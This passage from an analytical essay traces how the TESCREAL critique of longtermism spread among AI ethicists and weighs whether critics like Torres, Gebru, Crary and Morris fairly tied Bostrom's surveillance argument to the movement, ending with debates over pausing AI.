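Academics have criticized the argument too. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment written for the journal that published Bostrom's paper, the astronomer Ćirković argues that totalitarianism helps to create the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, heavy surveillance could produce more of the people it is supposed to catch.

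How much this matters depends on how many attackers it takes to cause a catastrophe. If the system stops 99 per cent of them, their number would have to grow a hundredfold before as many got through as without it. The margin is much thinner when one attacker is enough. If there are 7,700 potential attackers and each has a one in 10,000 chance of slipping past, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 54 per cent. If surveillance doubles their number, that chance rises to about 79 per cent. Ćirković doesn't measure the effect, and his main illustration is fiction. He would prefer to map possible technologies in advance, so that people can recognize the black balls and leave them in the urn. He describes his proposals more as additions to Bostrom's policy framework than as criticisms of it.

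Brennan complains that Torres treats the TESCREAL bundle as a single ideology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Rationalist community, wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Brennan grants that the label identifies assumptions the two men share, but believing one of the seven doctrines doesn't commit anyone to the rest. This is an objection to extending the surveillance charge to all seven movements. It applies less to Torres's 2021 essays, which were about longtermism.

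Brennan also finds little sign that members of these movements do anything extreme. Torres's examples include fundraising, working with governments and advising people on how to talk to journalists. But Cremer says in her forum post that she and Kemp went through 28 versions of their paper and lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. She says some people, often senior scholars, tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. She did not know whether the fear was justified. In the comments, MacAskill offered to help fund critical work, and someone from Open Philanthropy, a major funder, wrote that whoever gave such warnings did not speak for it. Cremer's account lends some support to Torres's complaints about pressure on critics, but it is not evidence that longtermists want a surveillance state.

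The fourth premise is weakest on surveillance. Belfield rejects Bostrom's argument for it, and Cremer, who attacks the argument as dangerous, describes herself and Kemp as longtermists. These writers show that people can share Bostrom's concern for the distant future and still reject his argument, though they are too few to show what most longtermists believe, and Torres is right that Bostrom did much to shape the movement.

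## How the critique spread among AI ethicists

In 2021, Torres criticised longtermism in essays for magazine readers. AI ethicists took up the critique about two years later, mostly through the acronym TESCREAL. By then, Torres and Gebru had made eugenics central to it.

Gebru proposed the joint paper in late 2022. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a later defence of the term, Torres recalls that the early drafts were almost unreadable. To describe Bostrom, Torres and Gebru had to write that he was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, written about the Singularity, shaped Rationalism and Effective Altruism, and co-founded longtermism, and then had to remind the reader of all this later. Torres coined the acronym so that they could call him a TESCREAList instead.

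In the same year Torres came across a 1996 email in which Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student, used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were "more stupid" than white people. Bostrom apologized in January 2023, though according to Torres he apologized for the slur and did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Later that month Torres opened *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, a series on the website Truthdig, with an essay on Bostrom, longtermism and eugenics.

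Gebru also came to the subject through eugenics. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 live event, she tells Torres that she suggested the paper to show how eugenic thinking influences the AGI movement. Neither mentions Bostrom's surveillance argument when describing how the paper came about.

### Social media, the press and Truthdig

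Gebru and Torres used the acronym on social media before they published anything about it. Torres notes that Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called it a conspiracy theory on the basis of a few posts, before either Gebru or Torres had given a talk or an interview about it.

Journalists began using the term TESCREAL in May 2023. In People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023), Samara Linton quotes a post in which Gebru wrote that the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle. Bengio had written about rogue AI and cited Bostrom. Linton describes Bostrom's email and his worry about "dysgenic pressures", and she urges readers to attend to exploitation, inequality, environmental damage and the concentration of power. She does not mention Bostrom's writing on surveillance. Dave Troy came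 closer to the charge of authoritarianism that month in The Washington Spectator, where he called TESCREAL a movement whose ends justify its means and set it against democratic governance.

Torres reports in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that by mid-June the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat had also used or looked into the word. Marc Andreessen, one of its targets, had also used it in his Twitter profile, which for a while read "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList". He later removed the label, and Torres thinks this was probably because he realized it wasn't a compliment.

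The same Truthdig essay explains each letter of the acronym for general readers. Torres also repeats a question from 2021: if the end is a utopia of astronomical value, "what exactly is off the table for protecting this future?" In Current Affairs, Torres had given preemptive violence and Bostrom's global surveillance system as examples of what might be justified. In Truthdig the example is Yudkowsky, who had written in Time that states should be willing to attack data centres to delay AGI, even at the risk of nuclear war. Torres adds that Yudkowsky, when asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, replied that enough should survive to form "a viable reproductive population".

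The new example is stronger in one way, because Yudkowsky was recommending a policy for the present, and his defenders can't reply that he was only working out what follows from a hypothesis. He also said that with enough survivors there would still be a chance of reaching the stars. This supports Torres's view that he was thinking about the far future, although someone who expects AGI to kill everyone now alive has reason enough to stop it even without caring about the far future. But an air strike on a data centre is an act of force between states, so it is poor evidence that longtermists would want to keep citizens under constant surveillance.

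### Why it appealed to researchers on present-day harms

Google fired Gebru in late 2020. She says it did so because she had raised concerns, including about large language models. At the Truthdig event, she said that CNN later asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, about those concerns, and that he called them minuscule compared with his own. Many researchers who study bias or labour conditions had a similar complaint, and Torres's 2021 argument that longtermism makes present harm look small gave them an explanation.

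Gebru applies the point to people AI companies affect now. She describes Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output, one of whom said that five months of the work had left him in such a state that he lost his family. She accuses companies of taking artists' work without consent. She also cites a racial discrimination case against Elon Musk's company, and argues that longtermism lets a billionaire treat such a case as minor compared with saving humanity.

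Another of her reasons concerned who was funding AI. More than ten years earlier, an acquaintance had told her about an Effective Altruism conference at which the investor Peter Thiel called AI the most important thing to work on. People who thought this way were then on the fringe of the field, so she could avoid them. By 2023 they were funding some of its largest companies, and she felt that they were "actually preventing me from doing my job".

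None of this depends on Bostrom's argument about black balls. Surveillance comes up at the event as something that companies and governments already do. Gebru speaks of people who are "algorithmically surveilled", of AI that officials use against refugees at borders, and of people falsely accused of crimes after face recognition misidentified them.

Gebru could have connected these harms to the High-tech Panopticon, but she did not do so at the event. Bostrom's scheme relies on software to judge from video what people are doing. Morris recounts in *What is TESCREALism?* (2024) that Gebru's own research showed facial recognition had trouble with faces that were not white. If the Panopticon's software had a similar flaw, it might send freedom officers after innocent people of some races more often than others. This objection to Bostrom's safeguards would have come from an expert in the relevant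 technology, and it would hold whatever his intentions were.

In one passage of the First Monday paper, Gebru and Torres argue that people worried about extinction neglect the danger of surveillance. Their example is Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about present harms such as biometric surveillance and answered that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online explainer that follows the paper closely, reproduces the passage. In 2021 Torres had made a different accusation, that longtermists were willing to impose surveillance. A person could be guilty of both, but Tegmark's answer shows only what he thinks is urgent.

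Torres raised the question of freedom at the event when discussing eugenics. Transhumanists call their programme "liberal eugenics" because it leaves enhancement to individual choice. Torres said there were good arguments that the programme would in practice become "very illiberal" and restrict people's freedom, but did not go into them.

### DAIR and the reference works

Gebru's institute, DAIR, collected the material on a TESCREAL page. One version of the page includes her 40-minute talk summarizing some of the findings, several of Torres's Truthdig articles, an op-ed she wrote for Wired, a podcast with both of them, and pieces from the Financial Times, Prospect and Politico. It also links to Torres's 2021 Current Affairs essay, which DAIR introduces as an account of how longtermism "actually justifies pursuing the social preferences of elites". The sentence about a global surveillance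 system comes near the end of that essay, and DAIR's page doesn't mention the charge.

After the *First Monday* paper came out in April 2024, Torres wrote a 16,000-word entry on TESCREAL for the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia*. Its abstract begins with the race to build AGI and traces the movement's roots to twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. In January 2025, the human rights consultant Anuja Jaiswal summarized the *First Monday* paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Her summary covers the argument about eugenics and AGI, as well as the environmental impact of large models, but does not mention Bostrom's surveillance argument or its conditions.

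### What other writers made of the charge

The philosopher Alice Crary is not an AI ethicist and doesn't use the acronym, but she cites Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis directly in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Radical Philosophy, spring 2023). She writes that on longtermist reasoning even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would seem to justify almost any means, and in a note she credits Torres with stressing this. She allows that not all longtermists "explicitly contemplate extreme or violent actions", but in a second note she adds "But see" and cites Bostrom's paper.

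That note is accurate, since Bostrom does contemplate extreme measures, but Crary mentions neither surveillance nor the conditions he attached to his argument. Readers who don't look up the paper cannot tell whether he had in mind policing, war or something else, and they won't learn that he left the final judgment open. Her own complaint about power is that rich longtermist foundations can shape public life with very little democratic control, and whether that is true doesn't depend on what Bostrom thinks about policing.

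David Z. Morris, who writes about the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, repeats the conclusion without the surveillance argument. He describes the TESCREAL ideologies as "crypto-authoritarian", calls longtermism a "disguised techno-authoritarian ethos" and warns that it leads back to the death camp. He cites Bankman-Fried's fraud, a passage in which Greaves and MacAskill set aside the first 100 or even 1,000 years of an action's effects, and Bostrom's remark that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind", which Morris calls a "pro-massacre sentiment". Bostrom was comparing how much disasters matter over the very long run, which may be callous, but he was not recommending a massacre. The 2019 paper, which describes freedom officers and patriot monitoring stations, would have been better evidence for the charge of authoritarianism.

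*Treacherous Utopia*, a 2024 feature in Farsight magazine, contrasts the views of Torres and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute who admits that he probably fits every letter of the acronym. Torres warns that believers could justify "extreme measures, including violence", compares longtermism with Nazism and the Taiping rebellion, and again cites Yudkowsky's proposed air strikes as the example. Sandberg replies that he has never met a longtermist who condones violence. He also wants to prevent "stable totalitarianism", as well as extinction, because it would limit the lives that future people could choose. Sandberg is therefore using longtermist values to argue against permanent dictatorship, but the feature doesn't mention Bostrom's paper, so he doesn't have to explain how his view fits with it.

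Other critics of Silicon Valley have reached a similar view independently. In his 2025 book, the astrophysicist Adam Becker attacks an "ideology of technological salvation". Torres says Becker wrote the book before coming across Torres's work with Gebru. In the passage Torres quotes, Becker objects to the belief that technology will make political struggle and inequality irrelevant, but he does not mention surveillance.

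By 2026 some writers were using the joint paper in arguments about the political power of technology companies. In a 2026 post on the blog Third Bit, the author lists the paper as a source and accuses the industry's leaders of claiming that they alone can lead everyone into a brighter future. "Every authoritarian movement tells this story", the author writes, adding that this one differs because its leaders control the platforms on which much of the world communicates. The accusation is based on what companies own today and does not depend on any claim about Bostrom.

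### Proposals to slow AI

A halt to AI development would be the closest real equivalent to Bostrom's preventive policing, since governments would have to make sure that nobody was secretly training forbidden systems. The surveillance could be much narrower than in the High-tech Panopticon, with inspectors in large data centres rather than tags around people's necks. Still, someone who thought that longtermists were inclined to authoritarian control might be expected to raise that objection to a halt.

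Gebru had other reasons for objecting to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. She told the Truthdig audience that the letter drew attention away from exploited workers, synthetic text polluting the information people rely on, and harmful uses of AI at borders and by the police. She also doubted the motives of Musk, who signed the letter and founded an AI company, xAI, three months later. In her view, he warns of an apocalypse whenever he can't control a company that says it is building AGI. She proposes requiring companies to disclose their training data and obtain people's consent to use it, with existing agencies enforcing these rules.

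In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres objects that Yudkowsky, who has called for an immediate shutdown of research on superintelligence, doesn't want to stop for good. Yudkowsky would build a superintelligence once somebody knew how to give it human values, and Torres argues that this condition is the only significant difference between him and Gil Verdon, a leading accelerationist who wants to build one now. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligent beings who cared about each other and had fun. Torres accuses both men of being willing to accept human extinction, a theme that also comes up in Torres's Jacobin podcast interview, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

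Torres does not call the shutdown authoritarian or ask how governments would enforce it. Brennan had asked the enforcement question about the moratorium Torres supports.
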